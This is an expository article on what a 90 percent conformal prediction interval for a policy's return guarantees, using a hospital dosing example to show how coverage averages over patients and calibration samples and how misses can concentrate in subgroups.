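# What a 90 percent conformal return interval guarantees for single episodes and particular contexts

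## How a conformal return interval is built and what its 90 percent averages over

Conformal prediction is a statistical method for attaching an interval to a model's prediction. It uses a fitted model and a set of past cases that were not used to fit it. For each new case, it gives a range of values guaranteed to contain the true value with a probability the user chose beforehand, often 90 percent. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed the idea from the late 1990s on. The method makes few assumptions. The model may be bad, the sample may be small, and the data may follow any distribution, which is why statisticians call the guarantee distribution-free.

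Since 2022, several research groups have applied conformal prediction to policies, which are rules for choosing actions, such as which treatment to give, which website to recommend, or how much stock to order. A conformal return interval predicts the total reward or cost that a policy collects from start to finish. Its 90 percent is a proven probability, but it is an average over several things, and how useful the interval is to any one patient or user depends on what those things are.

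As a running example, suppose a hospital has logs of several thousand patients with a severe infection, and someone proposes a new rule for dosing their drugs. The rule is a policy, which gives a probability to each dose for each condition a patient may be in. An episode is one patient's stay, from admission to discharge. The initial state, or context, x is the patient's record at admission (age, laboratory values, diagnoses). The return y is the total accumulated over the episode, here the number of days in hospital, so lower is better. The proposed rule is the target policy, and the doctors who produced the logs followed the behavior policy, perhaps without ever writing it down.

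Testing the rule on patients could be unethical, so the hospital wants to estimate the rule's effects from the logs. Researchers call this off-policy evaluation, and most of its methods estimate the average return. But an average of 12 days fits both a ward where everybody stays about 12 days and one where a tenth of the patients stay for 60. A confidence interval around the average doesn't help much, because it shrinks as data accumulate, however widely the patients differ. A prediction interval is meant to contain the return of a single episode, so it stays wide when episodes differ widely.

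### The interval under an unchanged policy

Take the easy case first. The hospital keeps its present practice and only wants to predict the next patient's stay. The standard recipe is split conformal prediction, which Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out in a form close to this:

1. Divide the logged episodes into two parts, and use one part to fit any model f̂ that predicts y from x.
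2. The other part holds the n calibration episodes. For each of them compute a score, a number for how badly the return fits the model's prediction. The simplest is the absolute error, s(x,y) = |y − f̂(x)|.
3. Sort the scores and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the cutoff q̂. Here α is the tolerated rate of misses, 0.1 for a 90 percent interval, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new patient with record x, return every y whose score is at most q̂. With the absolute error this is the interval from f̂(x) − q̂ to f̂(x) + q̂.

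Suppose the model's errors on 19 calibration episodes, in days and sorted, are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 3.0, 3.3, 3.8, 4.4, 5.2 and 9.0. Since (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, the cutoff is the eighteenth smallest error, 5.2. If the model predicts 12 days for the next patient, the interval runs from 6.8 to 17.2 days, and a stay of 18 days would be a miss.

The guarantee assumes that the 19 old episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to have come in any order. Independent draws from one distribution have this property. Because the hospital fixed the model before using the calibration episodes, the 20 scores are exchangeable too, and the new patient's score is equally likely to hold any rank from first to twentieth. That score exceeds the eighteenth smallest of the old scores only if it ranks nineteenth or twentieth among all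 20, which has probability 2 in 20. The interval therefore contains the return with probability 90 percent.

In general, if no two scores tie, the probability is exactly ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and exceeds it by at most 1/(n+1). The extra 1 in the formula counts the new episode. Because of it, a finite 90 percent interval requires at least nine calibration episodes. With eight, the interval would depend on the ninth smallest of eight scores, which is infinity by convention, so it would cover the whole number line.

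The argument does not require f̂ to be accurate. A poor model makes large errors on the calibration episodes, which raises the cutoff and widens the interval until it contains nine returns in ten. Using the calibration episodes twice can invalidate the guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who has two fitted models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration data. The choice of model then depends on the calibration episodes but not on the new one, so their scores are no longer exchangeable.

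The guarantee holds for any score chosen before calibration, so the absolute error can be replaced by a score that lets the interval's width vary between patients. The absolute error gives every patient the same margin of 5.2 days either way, whether they are a healthy 25-year-old or have failing kidneys. One alternative divides the error by σ̂(x), a second model's estimate of how much stays vary among patients like x, so intervals are wider for patients whose stays are harder to predict. Another alternative, conformalized quantile regression, starts from estimates of a low and a high quantile of y given x and moves both outward or inward by the same calibrated amount.

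### An upper bound on cost

When the return is a cost, such as length of stay, a hospital may need only an upper bound because it doesn't mind patients going home early. It can then use the signed error y − f̂(x) as the score, take the same ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest value, and add it to the prediction. By the same ranking argument, the cost is at or below this bound with probability at least 90 percent. Suppose the error of 5.2 in the example came from a patient who left earlier than predicted, while 9.0 and 4.4 came from patients who stayed longer. The eighteenth smallest signed error is then 4.4, and the upper bound for the patient with a predicted stay of 12 days is 16.4 days.

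The 10 percent of misses that a two-sided 90 percent interval permits may all fall above it, so its upper end is not guaranteed to be a 95 percent upper bound. Guaranteeing a limit on each side requires calibrating the two sides separately, each at α/2; Angelopoulos and colleagues leave the proof as an exercise. With α = 0.1, this takes at least 19 calibration episodes, and with exactly 19, each margin is the largest error on its side.

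A miss is also different from a breach, which is an episode whose outcome exceeds a safety limit. If the hospital's limit is 30 days, an 18-day stay with an upper bound of 16.4 days is a miss, but it is within the limit. A 35-day stay with an upper bound of 40 days is a breach, even though the interval contains it.

### Reweighting the logs for a new policy

If the hospital switches to the new dosing rule, the same kinds of patients will arrive, so the distribution of x stays the same. But the distribution of y given x changes, and the scores change with it. The ranking argument then fails because the next patient's score no longer comes from the same distribution as the logged ones.

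Taufiq, Ton and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits*, repair it with importance weights. Their setting is the contextual bandit, in which an episode consists of a single decision. The weight

w(x,y) = P_target(y | x) / P_behavior(y | x)

tells how many times likelier the return y is for a patient with record x under the target policy than under the behavior policy. To decide whether a candidate return y belongs in a new patient's interval, the method gives each calibration score the share

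p_i = w(x_i,y_i) / (Σ_j w(x_j,y_j) + w(x,y)),

where the sum runs over the n calibration episodes. The remaining share, w(x,y) divided by the same total, goes to an imaginary score of infinity. The cutoff is the smallest score at which the running total of shares reaches 1−α, and the candidate goes in if its own score is no larger. The cutoff now depends on the candidate, so a computer works through a grid of possible returns (100 of them in the authors' simulations). If every weight equals 1, all this reduces to the recipe above.

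In the example with 19 errors, the episodes behind 3.8, 5.2 and 9.0 would each have weight 2 if the new rule made them twice as likely as before. If the other 16 episodes and the candidate return have weight 1, the weights add up to 23. The scores up to 5.2 hold 20/23 of the total, or 87 percent, which is less than the required 90 percent, so the cutoff rises to 9.0. If the candidate return had weight 3 instead, the imaginary infinite score would hold 3/25 of the total, or 12 percent. Because that is more than 10 percent, the cutoff would be infinite and the interval would include the candidate however badly it fits the model. Returns that are much more likely under the new rule than in the logs widen the interval in this way because there is too little evidence to exclude them.

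The weights restore the guarantee because, if all n+1 episodes are unlabeled, the probability that a given episode is the one from the new policy is proportional to its weight. If the policy had not changed, each episode would be equally likely to be the new one. After the switch, an episode with weight 2 is twice as likely to be the new one as an episode with weight 1. By the definition of a quantile, episodes with scores at or below the weighted 90 percent quantile have at least 90 percent of the total weight, so the new episode is among them with probability at least 90 percent. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this for any shift between two distributions, and the theorem of Taufiq and colleagues is the case of a changed policy. Their theorem holds at every sample size, provided the weights are exact and the target policy never leads to returns that were impossible under the behavior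 policy.

Exact weights are rare, since they require the distribution of returns under both policies. Taufiq and colleagues estimate them from the training part of the logs. They fit one model of the doctors' choices and another of the return given record and action, then average the second over actions drawn from each policy. If the rule prescribes a dose that no doctor ever gave, the logs offer nothing to fit that second model on. With estimated weights ŵ the guarantee drops from 1−α to 1−α−Δ_w, where

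Δ_w = ½ E|ŵ(X,Y) − w(X,Y)|

and the expectation runs over episodes of the behavior policy. For a sense of scale, let half of the logged episodes have a true weight of 1.5 and an estimate of 1.3, and the other half a true weight of 0.5 and an estimate of 0.7. Every weight is off by 0.2, Δ_w is 0.1, and a nominal 90 percent interval has a guarantee of 80 percent. The hospital can't compute this loss, because it would need the true weights to do so. And Δ_w is itself an average over patients: weights that are badly wrong for a rare kind of patient barely move it.

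In a simulation with four actions and 5,000 calibration episodes, Taufiq and colleagues moved the target policy away from the behavior policy in two steps. The coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell from 90 percent to 87 and then 85. The weighted intervals, which correct for the change of policy, stayed at 90 or 91 percent, and their average length grew from 9.1 to 10.0. On a Microsoft data set of website recommendations, the ordinary method covered up to 96 percent, more than it needed to. Ignoring a change of policy can therefore make coverage too low or intervals wider than necessary, and an analyst generally won't know in advance which.

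Most treatments involve more than one decision. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (Foffano, Russo and Proutiere, 2023) extends the method to episodes with a fixed number of steps, where the return is the sum of the rewards. At each step of a logged episode, the target policy's probability of the logged action is divided by the behavior policy's, and the ratios are multiplied together. The weight w(x,y) is the mean of this product over behavior-policy episodes that start in x and end with return y. These products can grow quickly. If the new rule is twice as likely as the doctors to take the logged action at each of 20 steps, the product is about a million. When the returns and initial states take finitely many values, the paper bounds Δ_w, but the bound shrinks only in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of training episodes for the rarest pair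 of initial state and return, and it grows with the range of the products.

### What the probability averages over

The 90 percent describes what would happen if the hospital repeated the procedure many times with the fitted model unchanged. Each time, the hospital would collect fresh calibration episodes, compute the cutoffs, admit one patient at random, treat that patient under the target policy, and check whether the length of stay fell inside the interval. The length of stay would fall inside in at least 90 percent of repetitions. The repetitions would differ in the calibration data, the patient's initial state, the policy's choices (a policy may pick doses partly at random), and randomness in the environment, which here means how the patient's body responds.

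In symbols, let D be the calibration data and c_D(x) the probability that the interval built from D contains the return of a patient with record x. The theorem bounds the average of c_D(x) over both D and x. It puts no floor under c_D(x) for any particular pair. Statisticians distinguish several kinds of coverage by what they hold fixed before they average:

| Kind of coverage | Held fixed | Averaged over |
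|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Only the fitted model and score | Calibration data, initial state, policy's choices, environment's chance |
| Conditional | One initial state x | Calibration data, policy's choices, environment's chance |
| Group-conditional | Membership in a named group, such as patients over 80 | Calibration data, initial states within the group, policy's choices, environment's chance |
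| Calibration-conditional | The calibration data, and so the interval rule the hospital actually built | Initial state, policy's choices, environment's chance |

Angelopoulos and colleagues call coverage at a fixed x test-conditional and coverage with fixed calibration data training-conditional. All four kinds of coverage average over the randomness in the policy's choices and in the environment. If those were fixed too, the return would be a single number, and the interval would either contain it or not. Coverage of 90 percent at every initial state implies 90 percent coverage in every group and overall, but not the other way around. A doctor with a finished interval rule and one patient would most like to know c_D(x), the coverage with both the data and the patient fixed, but the table doesn't include it.

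Taufiq and colleagues also build sets with label-conditional coverage. Among episodes with the same outcome, these sets contain that outcome 90 percent of the time. For the hospital, this would mean 90 percent coverage among the patients who turn out to stay longest, though nobody can identify those patients at admission.

### What four off-policy theorems guarantee

Taufiq and colleagues state most plainly that their guarantee holds on average over X and the calibration data, and they list the lack of a general conditional guarantee among the method's limitations. Foffano and colleagues explain in a note to their main theorem that the probability is taken over the calibration data and a pair (X,Y) whose initial state is random. This is also marginal coverage, and it holds at any sample size if the weights are exact. Their theorem covers the return of a single episode, which is more useful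 than the expected return, although the paper introduces the quantity to predict as the value function, which is an expected return.

Zhang, Shi and Luo (2022) use more ambitious wording in *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction*. They motivate their method by the need to estimate the outcome of "each individual patient" and the effect of a new strategy on "each individual visitor" to a website, and they offer intervals for a return that starts from "any initial state". Suppose doctors give treatment A with probability 0.8 and treatment B with probability 0.2, while the target policy would give each half the time. For every logged patient, the method draws a pretend treatment, A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8, and keeps the patient only if the pretend treatment matches the real one. It keeps 16 percent of all patients with A and 16 percent with B, so the retained sample has the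 same half-and-half mix as the target policy. The share of patients kept depends on x, and a weight that depends on x alone corrects for this. The weights don't use a model of the return, and in the paper's simulations the method kept its coverage where a wrong return model caused the approach of Taufiq and colleagues to lose it.

The theorems of Zhang and colleagues bound the probability that Y falls in Ĉ(X) for a random X. For one decision, the bound holds at every sample size if the behavior policy is known, and in the limit of unlimited data if it is estimated. For several decisions, they prove the bound only in the limit. The weight is then one over the chance that a patient's whole sequence of treatments matches. The method has to estimate this chance because it depends on how patients develop between treatments. The result covers a reward that arrives at the final stage. For a hospital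 counting days, the return is the sum of rewards over all stages, and Zhang and colleagues leave an interval for that sum to future work.

Gan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon*, treat processes without a fixed end, in which a discount factor γ below 1 shrinks later rewards. Nobody can observe such a return in full, so the method adds up k observed rewards and draws the rest from a learned model of the return. In the limit of many calibration episodes, coverage is at least 1−α minus two terms. The first is an average weight error of the same form as Δ_w. The second comes from the return model's error, which is multiplied by γ^k and so shrinks as k grows. But a larger k also brings back the long products of action ratios. The introduction warns that a treatment policy may look good on average and "hide adverse effects for specific patient subgroups", and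 the paper later describes the interval as a range of plausible outcomes for "a new patient". The theorem averages over the new patient's initial state, so the interval could still have good coverage on average and poor coverage in a subgroup.

The theorems in these papers are stated correctly, but the 90 percent they guarantee is an average and may not hold for a particular patient. This is so even though the methods compute an interval from each patient's own record and predict an individual return, where older methods estimated a mean. The experiments don't establish coverage for individuals either, because they also report averages. Foffano and colleagues test on 2,000 randomly drawn initial states and average the results over 30 runs. Zhang and colleagues report coverage between 89.6 and 91.0 percent for four versions of their method on data from a short-video platform, pooled over all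 users in the evaluation.

When an interval's width changes with x, it is easy to mistake average coverage for coverage of each kind of patient. Suppose the hospital uses the scaled score, the model sets σ̂ at 1 day for routine patients and 3 days for frail ones, and calibration gives a cutoff of 1.8. Routine patients then get a margin of 1.8 days and frail patients 5.4. But σ̂ is only an estimate, and if the stays of frail patients vary far more than it suggests, their wider interval may contain the return only 60 percent of the time. If one patient in ten is frail, coverage of a little over 93 percent among the rest still brings the average to the 90 percent that calibration targets. Taufiq and colleagues prove that coverage approaches 90 percent at nearly every initial state as data accumulate, provided the estimated quantiles under the target policy converge to the true ones, an assumption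 they call rather strong. They also note, citing earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman, that no method can deliver exact conditional coverage without some assumption of that sort.

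## How misses gather in particular initial states and users

Simple accounting shows how often a 90 percent interval can miss one group of patients while its average coverage stays at 90 percent.

### The highest miss rate a group can have

Divide the hospital's patients into groups by anything known at admission, such as age or diagnosis. Let p_g be the share of episodes that come from group g, and m_g the share of that group's returns that fall outside the interval. The overall miss rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by size:

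p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + … + p_k m_k ≤ α.

No term is negative, so no single term can exceed α. Dividing by p_g gives

m_g ≤ min(1, α/p_g).

With α = 0.10, the interval can miss up to 20 percent of a group that makes up half of all patients, and up to 50 percent of a group that makes up a fifth. It can miss everyone in a group that makes up a tenth or less.

An interval with 90 percent overall coverage can miss every patient in a particular group. Suppose the model's errors on 9 percent of patients are all larger than its errors on the rest. The cutoff is roughly the 90th percentile of all errors, so it falls among the errors of the other 91 percent. The interval then misses everyone in the first group and another 1 percent of patients, which leaves overall coverage at 90 percent.

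The same people visit a website repeatedly, so an interval that misses for one kind of user can miss for the same person at every visit. Because p_g is the group's share of episodes, a large group of people who rarely visit can have a small p_g. If the least active half of users make a tenth of all visits, a valid 90 percent interval can miss on every one of their visits.

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states the same limit as a shortfall: coverage in a group with share p can fall below the target by at most α(1−p)/p, or α/p − α. A related bound needs no named groups. Let m(x) be the miss probability at initial state x. Its average over patients is at most α, so by Markov's inequality at most a share δ of patients can have a miss probability of α/δ or more. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) gives this as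 a coverage floor of 1 − α/δ that holds with probability 1 − δ. For a 90 percent interval, at least four patients in five therefore have coverage above 50 percent, but the floor for nine in ten is zero. The paper also gives a version that uses an estimate of how much coverage varies between cases and is tighter when coverage varies little.

The overall miss rate of the one interval rule the hospital has built replaces α, and this rate may be somewhat above 10 percent.

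### Stable and unstable patients

The misses don't have to come from a model that fails. Suppose the hospital's model predicts the mean stay of every patient correctly, and its errors follow a normal distribution. For stable patients, who make up 80 percent of admissions, the standard deviation of the error is 1 day. For unstable patients, the other 20 percent, it is 3 days. The hospital uses the absolute error as its score, and it has so many calibration episodes that chance in the cutoff no longer matters. The half-width q of the interval then solves

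0.8 × [2Φ(q) − 1] + 0.2 × [2Φ(q/3) − 1] = 0.90,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The solution is about 2.37 days.

For a stable patient, 2.37 days is 2.37 standard deviations, and the interval contains the return 98.2 percent of the time. For an unstable patient, it is only 0.79 standard deviations, and coverage is 57.0 percent. Average coverage is 0.8 × 98.2 + 0.2 × 57.0, or 90 percent. Among 1,000 patients, the interval misses about 14 of the 800 stable ones and 86 of the 200 unstable ones. If every miss fell on an unstable patient, that group's miss rate would be 50 percent, and it reaches 43 percent in this ordinary-looking example. The misses are also larger for unstable patients, whose stays fall an average of 1.7 days outside the interval when it misses, compared with a third of a day for stable patients.

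Coverage is uneven because one interval width serves two groups. A better prediction of the mean would not fix this, nor would more data, since the example already assumes as much as anyone could want. Coverage of 90 percent in each group would take half-widths of 1.64 and 4.93 days. These average 2.30 days across patients, slightly less than the pooled 2.37, which is wider than the first group needs and too narrow for the second.

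Raising the target coverage to 95 percent increases the half-width to about 3.47 days. The interval then covers nearly every stable patient but still misses a quarter of the unstable ones. Unstable patients make up 20 percent of the total, so with 5 percent of all patients missed, the miss rate among them can be at most 0.05/0.2, or 25 percent. Practically all the remaining misses therefore fall on the unstable group.

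Uneven coverage also makes average coverage depend on the mix of patients. If the share of unstable patients rises from 20 to 40 percent and the hospital keeps its 90 percent interval, overall coverage drops to 82 percent, even though coverage among stable patients and among unstable patients stays the same.

### Why some returns are harder to cover

A return can vary more from some initial states than from others because the policy is partly random. In a simulation by Taufiq and colleagues, the return is normal with mean a·x and standard deviation 1, where a is one of four actions numbered 1 to 4. At x = 0 the action makes no difference, so the return has a standard deviation of 1. At x = 6, one of their target policies picks action 4 with probability 0.7 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The mean then depends heavily on which action is picked, and the standard deviation of the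 return is about 6.2. Their score lets the interval widen with x. The version Gan and colleagues set out uses the absolute error as its score, so its interval doesn't widen with x, though their framework also allows scores that adapt.

Rare failures are harder still, because their size has little effect on the cutoff. In the earlier example with 19 calibration errors, the cutoff was the second-largest error, 5.2 days, and the largest was 9.0 days. If the worst patient's error had been 90 days, the cutoff would still have been 5.2 days.

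Suppose that in one group of patients, 80 percent go home after 7 days and 20 percent develop a complication and stay for 32. Their mean stay is 12 days, so a model that predicts means perfectly gives them the interval from 6.8 to 17.2 days. This interval contains every 7-day stay and misses every 32-day stay, so coverage in the group is 80 percent. If the group makes up a tenth of admissions, its misses account for only 2 of the 10 percentage points that the guarantee allows. All of these misses are on the harmful side, and each one breaches a 30-day limit. A symmetric interval around the mean can easily miss in this way when the return has a long tail in one direction, as lengths of stay and costs often do.

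The logs can also be thinnest for the very patients whose treatment would change most. Suppose the new dosing rule agrees with the doctors on stable patients. On unstable patients, the doctors choose drug A with probability 0.8 and drug B with probability 0.2 at each of ten decisions, while the rule would choose each half the time. The probability ratio at one step is 0.625 for A and 2.5 for B, and the mean of its square is 1.5625. Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, note that for independent steps with the same distribution this mean square is raised to the power of the number of steps. Over ten decisions it is about 87. A common approximation to the effective sample size divides the number of episodes by this figure, so 1,000 logged unstable patients carry about as much information as 12 equally weighted ones. For the stable patients every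 weight is 1, and no information is lost. (A method that averages the products over episodes with the same x and y loses less, but it has to estimate those averages from the same episodes.)

With exact weights, sparse data should make intervals too wide rather than too narrow, but estimating the weights can push coverage below the target. In a second simulation, with continuous actions, Taufiq and colleagues shifted the mean action by up to 2.5 standard deviations, and the average interval length grew from 4.75 to 8.45. At the largest shifts, the weights were estimated poorly and coverage fell below 90 percent, while intervals built with the true weights still reached 90 percent and were conservative. The shift was the same in every state x, so the experiment doesn't show misses gathering in particular states. However, a policy that differs from the logged behavior only for some patients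 would presumably lower coverage only for them.

Checking coverage on the logged treatments may not reveal that misses are concentrated in one group of patients. *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging* (2026) distinguishes coverage among the cases that actually received an action from coverage if every case had received it, and proves that controlling the first does not guarantee control of the second. Suppose intervals for drug B cover 98 percent of stable patients and 57 percent of unstable ones, and 95 percent of the patients who received B were stable. Coverage for B in the hospital's logs is then 96 percent, but it would be 57 percent under a rule that reserves B for unstable patients.

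### When the weights are wrong for one group

With estimated weights, the theorem of Taufiq and colleagues allows an overall miss rate of α + Δ_w, where Δ_w is half the average absolute error of the weights. The accounting is the same as before, and a group of share p has only the guarantee

m_g ≤ min(1, (α + Δ_w)/p).

The weight error can be concentrated in one group, so that group can account for all the permitted misses and all the extra misses that bad weights allow. Suppose the weights are exact for stable patients and wrong by 0.4 on average for the unstable fifth. Then Δ_w is ½ × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.04. The overall guarantee falls only from 90 to 86 percent, but guaranteed coverage for unstable patients falls from 50 to 30 percent, because their miss rate could be as high as (0.10 + 0.04)/0.2 = 0.70. With the same Δ_w, a group making up 14 percent of patients or less would have no guaranteed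 coverage.

Errors in the weights may well be largest where the weights are large. Taufiq and colleagues prove that if the behavior policy is known and the model of returns given state and action is off by at most a factor Γ, the error of each weight is at most (Γ² − 1) times the weight. With Γ = 1.1, a weight of 0.5 can be wrong by up to about 0.1 and a weight of 5 by up to about 1. A return gets a large weight when the new policy makes it much more likely than the behavior policy does. If the new policy changes treatment mainly for unstable patients, most of the large weights will be on those patients' returns.

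### Measured gaps in road safety and medicine

Three recent studies measured coverage by group in predictions of injuries, biomarkers and diagnoses. They show that gaps in coverage between groups occur in real data even when average coverage looks fine. None of the studies involves the return of a policy or a change from one policy to another, so they can't show how large the gaps are for returns.

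The largest is *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026), which covers 4.04 million car crashes in Texas from 2017 to 2023, with one driver drawn from each. The task is to predict the injury severity police recorded, on a five-step scale from none to fatal. Each prediction is a run of neighboring categories instead of an interval. Rafe and Das trained seven models, calibrated each with one threshold on 808,594 records, and tested it on 810,082 others. They chose four groups of drivers in advance. The table gives the results for the ordered logit, a simple statistical model, and for a form of gradient boosting, which had the largest gaps. The last column is calculated from the others.

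| Group of drivers | Share of test records | Coverage, ordered logit | Coverage, gradient boosting | Share of all misses, gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists | 1.1% | 84.1% | 58.3% | 4% |
| No seat belt or other restraint | 1.3% | 82.2% | 37.4% | 8% |
| Rural high-speed roads | 11.3% | 87.4% | 62.4% | 42% |
| Everyone else | 86.3% | 90.5% | 94.7% | 46% |
| All | 100% | 90.0% | 89.9% | 100% |

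The group rates, weighted by size, average to the total, as the identity implies. Under gradient boosting, 14 percent of drivers account for more than half of the misses. Coverage of 37 percent is still far above the minimum the guarantee allows, because α/p for unrestrained drivers is well above 1, so the sets could have missed all of them.

That figure is not typical, because Rafe and Das trained this model to give more weight to the rare severe injuries, which made its probabilities much worse than those of the other six. But each of the seven models covered motorcyclists or unrestrained drivers at 87 percent or less, and with over 8,500 test records in each of these groups, sampling error is only about 0.4 percentage points. Setting a separate threshold for each group brought coverage to between 89.8 and 90.7 percent for all 28 combinations of model and group. For unrestrained drivers,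 however, the resulting sets included 3.6 to 4.6 of the five categories on average, so they give an analyst little information.

The study by Zhong and colleagues is smaller but closer to the hospital example. They audit forecasts of how Alzheimer's disease progresses. A model uses data from a single visit to predict up to 26 measurements (brain imaging, protein markers and cognitive tests) 12, 24 and 48 months later. A forecast counts as covered only if all the measurements audited at a visit lie inside their bands. The data come from two research cohorts, of 400 and 658 people. Before looking at coverage, they named a high-risk subgroup for each of eight attributes, such as genetic risk, age and severity of dementia; for sex, they chose men by convention.

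With one of the two forecasting models and a 90 percent target, the population-wide band in the smaller cohort covered 90.6 percent of visits by men, but only 85.4 percent of visits by people aged 80 or over and 82.5 percent of visits by people with the most severe dementia ratings. The last figure is weak evidence on its own because it is based on only 40 visits and has a standard error of about 6 points. The stronger evidence is the pooled result across both cohorts and both models, in which coverage for subgroups defined by genetic risk or severity fell short by 6.1 points on average (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). Demographic subgroups had no average shortfall, though some had individual gaps.

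The paper's abstract attributes shortfalls in 57 of 68 audited combinations to population-wide bands. But in the results section, those bands fell short for 44 percent of high-risk subgroups, while bands calibrated on each subgroup separately fell short for 71 percent. The 57 probably counts combinations in which either method fell short.

Zhong and colleagues find the same cause as in the example of stable and unstable patients. The more a subgroup's large errors exceeded those of the population, the lower its coverage was (a correlation of −0.83 over 90 large cells). Calibrating each subgroup separately removes this cause but leaves too few calibration cases. Where theory calls for an infinite band, they use the largest observed error, which, with n calibration cases, covers only n/(n+1) of new ones. For people with two copies of the risk gene APOE4, separate calibration lowered coverage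 from 86.7 to 55.6 percent.

Their repair therefore has two further steps. It pools calibration errors from the other nine of ten data splits, which raises the typical number of cases per subgroup and forecast date from about 17 to 78, and it never lets a subgroup's cutoff fall below the population's. With all three steps, coverage reached 91.1 percent for people with two copies of the gene and 90.0 percent for those with the most severe ratings, whose bands were 2.1 times as wide as a pooled population band. Pooling lowers the proven overall coverage to roughly 80 percent for a 90 percent target, although measured coverage was on target. The repair fell short where risks combined, because about a dozen calibration cases remained for carriers of the gene who also had severe ratings. Their coverage stayed near 91 percent when the target was 95.

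In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) trained five neural networks to classify photographs of skin lesions into seven diagnostic classes. They calibrated each network on ten random draws of 500 images and averaged the results. Overall coverage matched the target, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles and below it for every other class, including melanoma. They show coverage by class only as curves, without giving the numbers. The paper also mentions coverage of 92 percent for white patients and 62 percent for black patients, but this is a hypothetical example. Diagnostic classes also differ from groups based on traits such as age, because a doctor knows a patient's age before the prediction but not the true diagnosis.

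A similar pattern appeared in forecasts about AI agents that are evaluated repeatedly. In *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026), intervals with an 80 percent target covered 80.4 percent of outcomes on average across 50 agents, but only 64.6 percent for agents with volatile results. Separate calibration raised coverage for the volatile agents to 80.4 percent, with intervals 22 percent wider.

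### Measurements under a target policy

Few studies measure how the coverage of policy-return intervals varies across initial states or users. Gan and colleagues draw 310 test points in each simulation and report overall coverage in their main experiments. Foffano and colleagues test their intervals on an inventory problem and vary how often the target policy departs from the best action. Their results show how coverage depends on the distance between the policies, but not how it depends on the initial state.

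The nearest thing to a measurement is in an appendix by Taufiq and colleagues. In their experiment with website recommendations, the outcome is the relevance of the recommended site on a scale from 0 to 4. They tested the weighted method on 5,000 episodes under a target policy and split the results by outcome:

| Relevance of the recommended site | Test episodes | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 266 | 70.0% |
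| 1 | 293 | 52.6% |
| 2 | 228 | 77.2% |
| 3 | 320 | 85.2% |
| 4 | 3,893 | 95.0% |
| All | 5,000 | 89.6% |

Recommendations with a relevance below 4, the less successful ones, were 22 percent of the episodes but about 62 percent of the misses. The prediction sets therefore left out the true outcome most often when the policy had done badly. Taufiq and colleagues attribute the coverage gaps to imbalance in the data. When they calibrated the sets separately for each outcome, a method called label-conditional coverage, coverage rose to at least 92.8 percent for every outcome.

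That correction does not carry over to groups of users, because an interval can cover every outcome equally often and still miss too often for one group. In the crash data, Rafe and Das found that, with the ordered logit and another common score, calibrating by injury category instead of with one threshold lowered coverage for unrestrained drivers from 87 to 63 percent.

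## What the guarantee says about the next episode and about a run of episodes

Before anyone knows who the hospital's next patient is, the chance that the 90 percent interval will miss is at most 10 percent, averaged over the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. Once the patient's record arrives, that limit no longer applies. In the earlier example, the chance of a miss is 2 percent for a stable patient and 43 percent for an unstable one.

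The intervals for the next thousand patients all depend on the same calibration episodes. If those episodes contained too few large errors, the cutoff is too low for every patient, and the intervals will miss the return for more than 10 percent of patients for as long as the hospital keeps the rule.

### The luck of the calibration sample

Let C be the coverage of the one interval rule the hospital has built, averaged over future patients. For split conformal prediction with independent episodes and continuous scores, C follows a known distribution,

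C ~ Beta(k, n+1−k), with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove this by replacing each score with the probability that a fresh episode has a smaller one. Whatever the distribution of the scores, these probabilities are uniform between 0 and 1. C is the probability that belongs to the cutoff, so it is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers, and that quantity has the Beta distribution above. Its mean is k/(n+1), which is the marginal guarantee. When (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number, its variance is α(1−α)/(n+2). For a 90 percent interval this gives:

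| Calibration episodes | Standard deviation of C | Chance that C is below 90% | Chance that C is below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 42% | 20% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 46% | 6% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 49% | under 0.001% |

More calibration episodes make coverage far below 90 percent unlikely, but close to half of all calibration samples still produce a rule that covers slightly less than 90 percent. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the marginal guarantee fixes only the mean of the Beta distribution. The chance of a bad calibration sample depends on the distribution's lower tail.

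A marginal guarantee alone allows much lower coverage for a particular sample. Full conformal prediction, an older variant that refits the model for every candidate return, has the same marginal guarantee. Yet Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for some scores, the fraction of samples on which its coverage is zero is close to α. Intervals built from such a sample would miss the returns of nearly all future patients.

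Successive misses are not quite independent, because they share a cutoff. *Conformal Tradeoffs* (2026) identifies the resulting distribution of future misses as Beta-binomial. The number of misses among the next m episodes has variance mα(1−α)(n+1+m)/(n+2). With 99 calibration episodes and 1,000 future patients, the hospital should expect 100 misses with a standard deviation of 31. If C were exactly 90 percent, the standard deviation would be 9.5. Treating more patients does not average out the extra variation, because they all get the same cutoff.

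### Why weights break the exact law

The proof requires a cutoff whose rank k is fixed in advance, but the rank of a weighted cutoff depends on which episodes carry the large weights. In the example with 19 errors, doubling three of the weights moved the cutoff from the eighteenth error to the nineteenth. After the policy changes, the weight also depends on the candidate return, so there may be no single cutoff for the law to apply to.

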